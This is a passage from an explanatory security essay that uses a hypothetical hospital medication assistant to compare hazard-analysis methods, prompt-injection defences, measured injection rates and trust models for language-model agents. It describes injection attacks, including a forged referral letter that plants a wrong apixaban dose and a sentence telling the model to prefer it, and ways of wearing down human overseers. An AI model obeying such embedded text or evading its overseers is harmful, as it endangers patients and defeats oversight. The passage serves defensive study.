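| One of the scenarios | Someone has maliciously altered the phone's software | Someone has replaced the valid key with a forged one |

These counts don't show which method finds more, because registering involves several functions and encryption is only one of them. The scenarios also overlap. The altered phone software in the STPA-Sec analysis corresponds to three scenarios in the data-flow analysis: the phone skips encryption but reports success, it uses a forged key, or it uses an altered algorithm. One fault in the encryption function can also affect several services, including registration, login and locking the doors. The data-flow analysis thus locates a problem in the software, and STPA-Sec identifies which services it would disrupt.

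An earlier version of the paper, *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020), reported that the new method found every scenario the original did, plus others, such as an attacker using up computing resources to delay a function. It also acknowledged that the same people had done both analyses, which might have influenced the results. The 2021 version drops the claim about coverage and presents the method as a complement to the original. One of the reviewers, whose comments are in PeerJ's *Review History*, had asked why STPA-Sec's lack of information-technology detail should count as a limitation, and suggested describing the new method as a change of scope.

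The worked example partly supports the reviewer. STPA-Sec did find a leak, in which the phone registers successfully but someone intercepts and decrypts the account name and password. So the original method can find breaches of confidentiality, at least if leaks are on the list of vulnerabilities and the data travels with a command, unlike the provider's stored prompts.

A single toy example can show that two diagrams lead analysts to ask different questions, but not how often an analyst using either one would miss something in a real car. Empirical studies would give better evidence, but only a few have compared methods of this kind, according to *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

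Other combined methods also favour safety. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, generate attack-fault trees, which trace an accident back to both faults and attacks. In their example, a drone may hit a person because a rotor is damaged, or because an attacker floods its network and control messages get lost. They consider confidentiality only where a breach could lead to a failure. They estimate an attack's likelihood from public scores of how likely people are to exploit a known flaw. This lets them automate the calculation, but the scores can't reflect who might want to attack this particular drone.

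For the ward, it seems best to write one list of losses and then draw both diagrams. The control structure would show the missing order for the patient with failing kidneys, and the data flow diagram would show the stored prompts.

### Joining two analyses by an assumption

Industrial plants have separate standards for the safety of electronic systems (IEC 61508) and the security of industrial control systems (IEC 62443). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes both, and explains how to use them together in *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019). The report leaves safety and security to the people assigned to each, and treats their two risk assessments as parts of a larger one that includes a trade-off analysis.

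The link between them is the security environment, which IEC defines as an area "where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Inside such an area, safety engineers can analyse broken parts and mistaken commands much as they did before they had to consider attackers. On the ward, they could assume that nobody has altered the dose checker and that only nurses can approve drafts, while the security team makes sure that both are true.

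This lets each profession keep its own methods and evidence, and a newly discovered attack doesn't require a new hazard analysis as long as the countermeasures still hold. But the safety engineers' conclusions depend on the broad assumption that the countermeasures are effective. If that assumption is false, the conclusions can't be relied on.

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they shut it down in dangerous conditions, such as unsafe pressure. The intruders installed malware, later named Triton, that could change what the controllers did. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the attack being discovered. Nobody was hurt. If the malware had worked unnoticed, the plant could have kept running without its automatic protection while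 its safety calculations still looked sound.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a safety controller fails to act once in 1,000 emergencies if the security environment holds, and always fails if an attacker has taken control of it. If q is the chance that an attacker has done so, then

P(controller fails) = (1 − q) × 1/1,000 + q × 1.

If q is only 1%, the result is about 1.1%, or eleven times the original figure. Nobody can measure q with any confidence, so leaving it out of the reliability calculation is sensible. But the safety team then has to treat the security environment as something that can fail.

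STPA's second kind of constraint suits this, because it requires designers to detect a violation and limit the harm. The hospital could split its assumption into specific claims, each with someone responsible for it and a plan in case it is false. For instance, a program could compare every night the dose checker's code with the approved version. If they differed, the ward would stop using the assistant and a pharmacist would check doses by hand. The language model is a harder case, because the hospital would have to claim that no letter can give it commands, and checking a letter's sender and signature doesn't establish that.

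The 2019 edition is still current. CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), the European version, came up for review in early 2026 and was confirmed in February. The draft third edition of part 2 of IEC 61508 refers readers to the same guidance and mostly leaves malicious acts to security standards. A successor is in preparation. DIN's *Framework for safety and security*, a German project begun in April 2025, describes a document with requirements as well as recommendations.

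### The right to intervene as a privilege

A team can also add control to a data flow diagram, instead of adding attackers to a control structure. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) does this for the people who watch over an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Several of the researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper starts from the premise that oversight is itself worth attacking, because disabling it removes the protection it provides.

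In most threat models, a privilege is a right to do something in the system, such as writing data or running a program. Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene, so whoever can stop or correct a component has a higher privilege than that component. Their diagram has five privilege boundaries. Two of these separate users from the AI system and from the overseers. The other three separate the overseers from the AI system, their own management and an outside advisory board. Ditz and colleagues draw the overseers as a process because overseers play an active part, whereas most data flow diagrams would show them as an outside party.

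The change widens the STRIDE categories. Elevation of privilege now includes an AI system gaining the ability to overrule its overseers, and denial of service includes cutting the network connection they would use to intervene. Ditz and colleagues also list the conditions for effective oversight as assets to protect. Overseers must understand the system, be able to influence it, control their own actions and have the right intentions. An attacker could therefore target their intentions with bribes or their self-control with threats of violence.

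On the ward, this puts a boundary between the language model and the nurse, who can reject its drafts. The team would then ask how an intruder could take away that power without stealing a password. The intruder might add so many plausible drug changes to incoming letters that the nurse approves the resulting drafts without reading them. An analyst using ordinary STRIDE would be less likely to find this attack, because every program is still running and every approval really comes from the nurse.

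The extension works less well if the team tries to put everyone on a single scale of privilege. The dose checker and the nurse can each reject a draft that the other would accept, yet neither can overrule the other. It would be clearer to write next to each boundary who may intervene in what. Drawing the diagram also doesn't lead the team to ask whether an intervention comes too late, which an STPA analyst would ask about every command. Ditz and colleagues analyse a general model of oversight, not a working system, so they can't say how many threats an ordinary analysis would have missed.

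### From losses to rules for an agent

Some recent research applies STPA to language-model tools and looks for accidents and attacks in the same analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* does this for its own hazard analysis tool, treating the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards include a report released with unresolved errors and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis.

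Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, derive rules for an agent's tool calls. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and each tool works correctly.

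The analysis starts with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so a late message is a loss too. Doshi and colleagues then work out which behaviour could cause each loss and turn the resulting requirements into two exact rules:

- No email may contain data that is private from its recipient.
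- Directly after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

The first rule restricts where data may go, much as a trust boundary does. The second requires an action, which a list of forbidden data flows cannot do. Software outside the agent would check every tool call against the rules and ask the user only about uncertain or high-stakes cases.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems so that a program can search for violations. Without the rules, the program quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email. It found no such runs up to a fixed length once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. They tested only a model of the system, and the software to enforce the rules on a real agent was still being planned. The result also assumes that every piece of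 data is labelled correctly, for example as "private".

The method is less thorough than STPA. As Doshi and colleagues describe it, the analyst goes straight from losses to behaviours, without drawing a control structure or going through the four ways a command can be unsafe. They also limit it to agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to state exact requirements for an agent that can do anything. They write that in safety-critical settings, it may be right to give an agent very little autonomy or not to use one at all.

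The ward assistant's task is narrow enough to try it. The hospital could derive a rule from H-1, the hazard of a wrong drug or dose: the agent program may not submit a dose taken from a letter until someone has confirmed it with the patient or the clinic. This rule would stop the apixaban order. But the letter and the patient record are in the same prompt, and the agent program can't reliably determine which one the model relied on. To be safe, the hospital would have to require confirmation for every draft the model writes after reading a letter, which could mean a phone call for almost every new patient.

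## Why a language model does not separate instructions from data

Any trust boundary around a referral letter ends at the model's input. Until then, the letter is a separate piece of data with a known sender. Inside the model, the letter, the patient record and the hospital's instructions all feed into one calculation, so the agent program can't determine which document a draft order relies on.

### Database queries and prompts

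Engineers solved a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. Suppose a program on the ward finds letters by clinic name. If it pastes whatever the user types into a database command, someone can type a name followed by a second command, and the database may run both.

The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the clinic's name separately. The database engine works out the structure of the command before it uses the name:

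result = execute(parse(c), v),

where c is the command with the gap and v is the value that fills it. Only c goes through the parser, the part of the engine that recognises commands. If v contains a command, the engine looks for a clinic with that odd name and finds none. The hospital doesn't need a list of malicious names, because a malicious name has no more effect than a misspelt one.

A language model has no separate input for values. It calculates

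P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all n tokens so far. The hospital's instructions might be the first 400 tokens, the patient record the next 1,600 and the letter the rest. The model turns every token into a list of numbers and applies the same learned weights to all of them, whoever wrote them. Chat software does add markers that show whether a message came from the developer, the user or a tool. But the markers are tokens too, and they affect the output only as far as the model has learned to take notice of them.

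Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compare this mixing of instructions and data to early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice. People learned to make free long-distance calls by imitating the control tones. Later networks moved the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a separate channel for language models too, but they see no straightforward way to build one with current designs.

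### One letter's path through the ward assistant

The intruder's letter contains a false apixaban dose and an instruction for the model to prefer the letter to the patient record. When the agent program fetches the letter, it can still identify exactly which text came from the clinic. It adds this text to the prompt after a marker for tool results.

From then on, only a few tokens indicate where the text came from. In the prompt, the patient record gives the dose as 5 milligrams and the letter gives it as 10. When the model writes the dose in the draft order, both figures, the hospital's instructions and the intruder's sentence all affect the probabilities. If training has taught the model to disregard commands in tool results, the intruder's sentence may have little effect. Otherwise it makes 10 more likely. The finished draft does not show why the model chose that dose.

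If the hospital asked the model which source it used, the model would produce its answer by the same kind of calculation, with the intruder's sentence still in the prompt.

### The inherently confusable deputy

For this reason, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The argument has four steps:

1. The remedies for SQL injection and similar flaws enforce a difference between data and instructions that already exists in how the machine processes them.
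2. A language model has no such difference, because all it does is predict the next token.
3. Detecting injections, marking data and training the model to give priority to instructions are all attempts to add the difference to a technology that lacks it.
4. Such additions can make attacks rarer or less damaging, but they can't rule them out.

David C concludes that designers should plan for a model that an attacker can always confuse. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

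Hardy's compiler was also open to confusion, but its programmers could fix it because they knew at each point in its code whether it was acting for the customer or the company. The ward's language model doesn't have separate code for following the hospital's instructions and for reading the clinic's letter. Every token of the draft can depend on both, so the hospital can't attach the clinic's limited authority to one part of the model's work.

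The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute for current models. The fourth is less certain, because a model could learn to make the distinction reliably even though nobody built it in. David C writes in one place that the risk can't be mitigated and in another that it "may never be totally mitigated".

### Instructions that an agent has to follow

Agents need to follow some of the instructions they find in data, so a rule against following any of them would be too strict. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation has to change an agent's behaviour, since the agent learns from it how to use the tool. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue (a report of a problem or task on a software development site). The agent finds that the issue depends on a second one and decides to summarise both. The user never mentioned the second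 issue but would probably want it included.

Referral letters are also full of instructions. "Stop apixaban two days before the operation" is phrased as a command, and a good assistant would put it into the draft schedule. Hines and colleagues describe accidental injection, in which a model wrongly acts on text that its writer meant for a human reader. The wording of a sentence therefore doesn't determine whether the model should act on it.

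Christodorescu and colleagues suggest checking where an instruction came from and how much it would change. By this test, the clinic may propose when its patient should stop taking a drug, but it may not change how the ward's model weighs its sources. The intruder's sentence fails, but a forged instruction to double one patient's dose would pass, because it comes from the clinic's account and changes only what a referral letter normally changes.

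The same paper compares following such instructions to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches additional code while it is running, as web pages constantly do. A browser can identify the address each script came from, reject a script altered since the page's developer approved it, and run outside content in a sandbox, which limits what the content can reach. Agents have no equally good way to establish where an instruction came from, and training a model to rank instructions gives at best a sandbox that works some of the time. Website owners also decide which scripts to load, whereas people often give an agent a vague task because they want it to find out the details.

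### Privilege levels from training

A nurse reads the hospital's rules and a clinic's letter with the same eyes, but wouldn't approve every draft on the ward because a letter said to, since the nurse has learned who may give which orders. Perhaps a model can learn this too. If so, the fourth step of David C's argument is too pessimistic.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues tried to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, to rank instructions by their source. They compare an ordinary model to a computer that runs every program with the full privileges of the operating system. Their hierarchy gives the developer's message the highest privilege, the user's messages less, and the results of tools the least. The model should follow a lower-privilege instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, a developer's car salesman bot should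 speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but should not obey an order to sell a car for a dollar.

Wallace and colleagues taught the model to follow compatible instructions by splitting a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placing them at different levels. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one. In one test, the developer's message asked for a translation into Spanish, and the text to translate contained an instruction to print a certain command. A model without this training printed the command, while the trained model translated the instruction.

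The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. The second result is the best evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of known attacks. Describing the hierarchy in the developer's message was much less effective.

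Wallace and colleagues note that a model that never followed lower-level instructions would resist injection but would be much worse at following instructions in general. They nevertheless trained their model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results, and left a more fine-grained rule for later work. They expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

OpenAI later trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts of this kind. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 when the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, but stayed at 0.86 when they conflicted with the system message above them. Its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

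*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also connects these levels to older security models. It describes a hierarchy of five levels with a "no write up" rule, under which a tool's result must not override the platform's safety rules. This closely resembles Biba's rule that a program may not alter data more reliable than itself. However, training only makes a forbidden action less likely, while a computer that enforces Biba's rule blocks it.

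The levels also depend on the software outside the model that labels each piece of text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect privileged labels gives more influence to any text that carries one. If the ward's programmers pasted referral letters into the hospital's instructions, this training would make an injection in a letter more likely to work.

### Marking the data

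A developer who can't retrain the model can still mark the untrusted text. Hines and colleagues tested three ways to do this. The developer can put a symbol before and after the text, insert a symbol between its words, or convert it into an encoding that the model can read. In each case, the developer also explains the marking in the prompt and instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

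In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised 1,000 documents containing injections that told it to reply with a single keyword. About half of the attacks or more succeeded when the text was unmarked. Putting symbols at the beginning and end of the text roughly halved the success rate, putting them between the words reduced it to about 3%, and encoding the text reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at its ordinary tasks, but it did little harm to the more capable GPT-4.

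Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why marking helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that inserting symbols works mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar tokens, which the model is less likely to react to, rather than by creating a boundary that the model follows. The defence would therefore probably work badly against attacks in some languages.

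### Attackers who adapt

These early tests mostly used attacks prepared in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let attackers revise their attempts against each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

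| Defence | Prepared attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the data | About 1% | More than 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

Separate programs that look for injections did little better. Attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers as a group succeeded in every case.

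The intruder at the clinic would have a harder job than the automated attackers in these experiments, which received feedback after each attempt, because the intruder can't see what the ward's model does with a letter. But the intruder may be able to practise on the same model, since the provider sells access to other customers. The experiments also did not include OpenAI's instruction hierarchy among the 12 defences, and newer models have had much more training against injection.

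OpenAI, for example, built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its injections to train GPT-5.6, which became "highly resistant" to GPT-Red's attacks. Nasr and colleagues had recommended something similar, but wrote that training gives meaningful protection only when the attacks keep improving during the training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

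### Injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and The Decoder reported them for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) give figures for OpenAI's models.

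| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming tasks, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
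| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | A test by the security firm Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Models are clearly getting better at this. In Gray Swan's test, the rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 5.5%. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections. The indirect rates matter for the ward because the intruder writes in a letter and never talks to the model. These rates are far higher than the direct rates for both OpenAI models.

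The rate also depends on how often an attacker can try. If each indirect injection had an independent 2.87% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 would work is

1 − (1 − 0.0287)⁵⁰ ≈ 77%.

Real attempts are not independent. If each attack on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% within 25 attempts, but the measured rate was still below 80% after 200. Some scenarios apparently resist repeated attacks, so neither a single-attempt rate nor a formula that assumes independence can replace a test with many attempts.

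A measured success rate of zero does not rule out successful attacks. Zero successes in the 129 browsing scenarios would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that Opus 5 will meet. They are not, because attackers don't choose at random from a benchmark. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an outside firm test a setting in its programming agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this agent and succeeded about 60 to 80% of the time, though in a small sample.

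Security companies have found other failures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test based on realistic office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Reco tested Anthropic's Fable 5 in an assistant for sales staff. The developer had instructed the model to treat the contents of customer records as data and never to obey them, but a note planted in one record still got it to look up an unrelated company's deals. These companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in finding failures, but one documented success is enough to show that the model doesn't always follow the instruction. The ward would rely on the same kind of instruction for its letters.

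A low measured rate of successful attacks is good evidence that a model resists the tested attacks under the same conditions and for the same number of attempts. It can justify choosing one model over another, and it suggests that careless or opportunistic attackers will usually fail. It doesn't measure how likely a determined attacker is to fail against a different prompt and different tools. As Nasr and colleagues write, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

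Injection rates also count only the cases in which a model follows an attacker's instructions. If the intruder changes the dose in the letter without adding an instruction, the model may still copy 10 milligrams into the draft order, because its task includes reading doses from referral letters.

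## The case for and against treating the model as a trusted component

An apixaban order can be wrong even when no one has injected a command. To stop it, someone or something has to notice that 10 milligrams twice a day is the wrong dose for a patient with an irregular heartbeat but no blood clot. The dose checker can't notice this, but a nurse or a language model might. If the hospital promises that every order suits the patient, it has to rely on the nurse, the model or both, and whichever it relies on is a trusted component.

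### Judgements that ordinary code can't make

The designers could try to replace the judgement with a rule, such as requiring a blood clot in the patient record for any apixaban dose above 5 milligrams. But the record may mention the clot only in a free-text note, or the letter may report a clot that the clinic found yesterday. The hospital would also need such rules for every drug and condition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the rule "do not share sensitive data". Whether something is sensitive depends on the context, and the formal languages engineers use for security policies can't express that.

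Designers can call a model untrusted and still depend on it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, places every language model and classifier outside the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure could break the security policy. It also acknowledges that some policy decisions, such as how to classify a document, may depend on a classifier. The trusted code then ensures that the system acts on the classifier's output, but that output can still be wrong. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a monitor for tool calls, warns of a similar problem with the ordinary software around an agent. Leaving that software out of the trusted computing base "does not remove these dependencies".

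Having a person make the judgement instead of the model shifts the trust to that person. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore counts the human operator as part of the trusted computing base whenever the system accepts the operator's approval.

People may also be less reliable than a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a programming agent and had to approve its commands. Partway through, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while a filter based on a language model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

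Anthropic sells the agent that includes this filter, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and careful reviewers might do much better. A nurse has training and is responsible for the patient. Still, it would be odd for the ward to reject the model because it makes mistakes and then rely entirely on a nurse with a dozen drafts to read.

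*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues that a capable model can sometimes act as a trusted third party between people who don't want to show each other their data. For example, two hospitals might use one to find out whether they are treating the same patient. For this to work, the model must be trustworthy and keep no memory of the data, and other mechanisms must control what information leaves. Critics of trusted models doubt that anyone can establish that a model is trustworthy.

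### Inside or outside the trusted computing base?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) seem to contradict themselves in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents. They include the developer's instructions and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in the trusted computing base. But they also call the model an "untrusted code generator" and want other software to validate its output before anything runs it.

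The two statements concern different properties. The hospital relies on nobody having tampered with the weights, since anyone who replaced them could influence every draft order. It doesn't have to assume that every draft is right, and even the genuine model can misread a letter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running models in protected hardware that provides evidence of which computation took place. That evidence could show the hospital that the right model read the letter, but not that the model read it correctly.

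However, the statements are compatible only if the validation is incomplete. If software caught every harmful output, altered weights couldn't break the policy, so the weights would not belong in the trusted computing base. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that keeps the weights outside the trusted computing base for actions. Ordinary code decides which actions may go ahead, based only on where each input came from. Even a supplier that deliberately trained the model to misbehave could not gain the authority to act, although it could still influence what the model writes.

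*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) excludes the agent's own model from the trusted computing base but uses two other language models as filters. One screens incoming text for manipulation, and the other judges whether an action fits the user's goal when fixed rules can't decide. Trusting a filter while distrusting the agent it supervises is consistent. However, the paper's security analysis omits the filters from its list of trusted components, while its discussion of limitations includes them and identifies this as a weakness. The filters should be counted as trusted because their decisions directly affect what the agent reads and does.

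Zou and colleagues reply that fixed rules decide most cases and that the operating system blocks access to anything not on a predefined list. This limits the damage, but the system uses the second filter for ambiguous or high-impact actions, where a mistake is likely to matter most.

Other designs avoid trusting the model by guaranteeing less. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's stored memory, proves properties that hold even if the models reading that memory are hostile. But if a model picks the wrong value from several that the user has entered or approved, *PerMIT* counts this as a "utility failure" outside its threat model. Similarly, Shkolnikov calls it a quality failure when a model's answer follows an injected instruction without gaining any authority. These limits are reasonable for a security proof, but on the ward a utility failure can cause a serious bleed.

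A design that treats the model as untrusted may still rely on the company that runs it. Hempel and colleagues, for example, assume that the model provider does not collude with the attacker. The ward would have to make the same assumption about its model provider before sending it patient records.

### The objection to a probabilistic base

Christodorescu and colleagues object to building security on a component that enforces a policy only most of the time. They contrast such a component with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks areas of memory as data so that the processor never runs their contents as a program. Engineers can build other defences on this feature because it works every time, which they could not do if it only usually worked.

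The case against treating the model as a trusted component rests on three arguments. If a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, although engineers can prove this for some conventional programs. And because a model represents text as continuous numbers, attackers can use search and optimisation to find inputs that look harmless but get past it. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that provable defences built on such a model may be impossible.

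Randomness alone does not explain the risk of trusting a model. Even if a developer makes a model always give the same answer to the same input, an attacker can still search for an input that it gets wrong. Cryptography also depends on probabilities, yet it is a sound basis for security. An attacker who can only guess at a random 128-bit key has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success per guess, so even a billion billion guesses would succeed with a probability below one in 10²⁰.

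*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, co-written by several of the same researchers, therefore accepts probabilistic components if their failure rates are bounded as in cryptography, where the bounds hold against attackers as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. A model's 99% score has no such basis, because it only describes the inputs that someone chose to test. There is also no exact specification of what the model should allow, so it isn't clear what a proof would have to establish.

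### A thousand attempts

Suppose a model screens referral letters for attacks and catches 99% of them. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and each has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

The attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding after 69 attempts. For that chance to stay below 1% over all 1,000 attempts, the model could miss no more than about one attack in 100,000.

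As the repeated attacks on Opus 4.6 showed, real attempts are rarely independent. If the model always gives the same answer to the same letter, 1,000 copies of one letter amount to a single attempt, and the chance of success stays at 1%. Different attacks can also fail for the same reason. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an Anthropic model from late 2025, which Gray Swan tested with strong injections:

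| Attempts | Expected success rate if independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the risk here, although 63% is still far too high for a hospital. Extra safeguards don't necessarily solve the problem. VentureBeat reports that they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface.

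The formula can also underestimate the risk. If an attacker learns from each refusal, later attempts become more likely to succeed. An attacker who has practised on the same model elsewhere may need only one letter, and the 99% figure is of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a letter that someone has already tested on it.

Designers can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic's programming agent goes back to asking the user for approval after the filter has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% in three attempts and 18% in 20. Such limits make it harder to experiment on the live system, but they don't stop an attacker whose first attempt works.

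### Failure rates and additional barriers

A safety engineer might reply that every hospital already relies on fallible people and equipment. Nobody can prove that a nurse will always notice a wrong dose, so engineers estimate how often each safeguard fails, allow for uncertainty in the estimate, and add barriers that fail for different reasons.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, work out this reply for agents. Christodorescu is one of the co-authors. An engineer tests a fallible tool, such as a detector of personal data, N times and counts k failures. An upper bound on its failure rate is

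u = F⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, N − k),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution and α is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. If the ward's model misread 3 of 1,000 test letters, its measured error rate would be 0.3%, and the engineer could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.8%.

A monitor then combines such figures over everything the agent has done, without assuming independence. In one example, a classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message contains confidential company information and a 25% chance that another does. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% would let the agent send both to an outside service. But the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as

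0.45 + 0.25 = 70%,

which is the case if the two are never confidential together. A monitor that applies the 50% limit to this total blocks the transfer.

Adding up the miss rates for each attempt gives a safe upper bound on the chance that at least one attack gets through, but the bound becomes useless when there are many attempts. For a model that misses 1% of attacks, it reaches 100% after 100 attempts.

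A more serious limitation is that Solko-Breslin and colleagues have to assume that tool failures don't depend on what the attacker does. They suggest this may be reasonable if a tool receives input only from sources an attacker can't influence, or if it is robust against the changes an attacker can make. The ward's model reads letters from outside, and nobody has shown that it is robust in this way. The 0.8% bound therefore covers honest letters like the ones in the test, including those with a clerk's untidy phrasing, but not letters worded by an intruder. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise treats how a system works without an adversary and how well it resists one as separate properties, so the hospital can't infer the second from the first.

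Additional barriers help most if they don't depend on the same information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one layer that scans the documents an agent reads for injected instructions and another that judges the agent's actions. The second layer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the documents or the agent's explanations, so an attacker can't address it directly. In tests, the second layer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. Anthropic says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

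Adding a person may help less than expected. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the filter missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of them. If their mistakes had been independent of the filter's, the testers should have rejected about 16. The numbers are small, but the commands that got past the filter seem to have generally looked harmless to people too.

A second model can share the first one's weaknesses, even if it comes from another company. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, tested several models with injections optimised against Claude Opus 4.7. The injections succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard got past both together.

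The ward therefore needs a barrier that the letter can't influence. For instance, a second model could compare each draft order with the patient record without seeing the letter or the intruder's sentence in it. It might well flag 10 milligrams of apixaban for a patient with no recorded clot. It would also flag some correct drafts, because a letter can contain new information that isn't in the record yet. A call to the patient could settle those cases. The hospital could then rely on the first model to read honest letters at a measured error rate, without relying on it to resist an intruder.

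## Treating the model as an untrusted processor of input

Fabrikam's designers assumed that a salesperson's laptop might send their server anything. The designers of an agent can assume the same about its language model. They accept that its output may be whatever an attacker wants, and leave it to ordinary code to decide which tool calls to run. They can then count a policy as enforced only if

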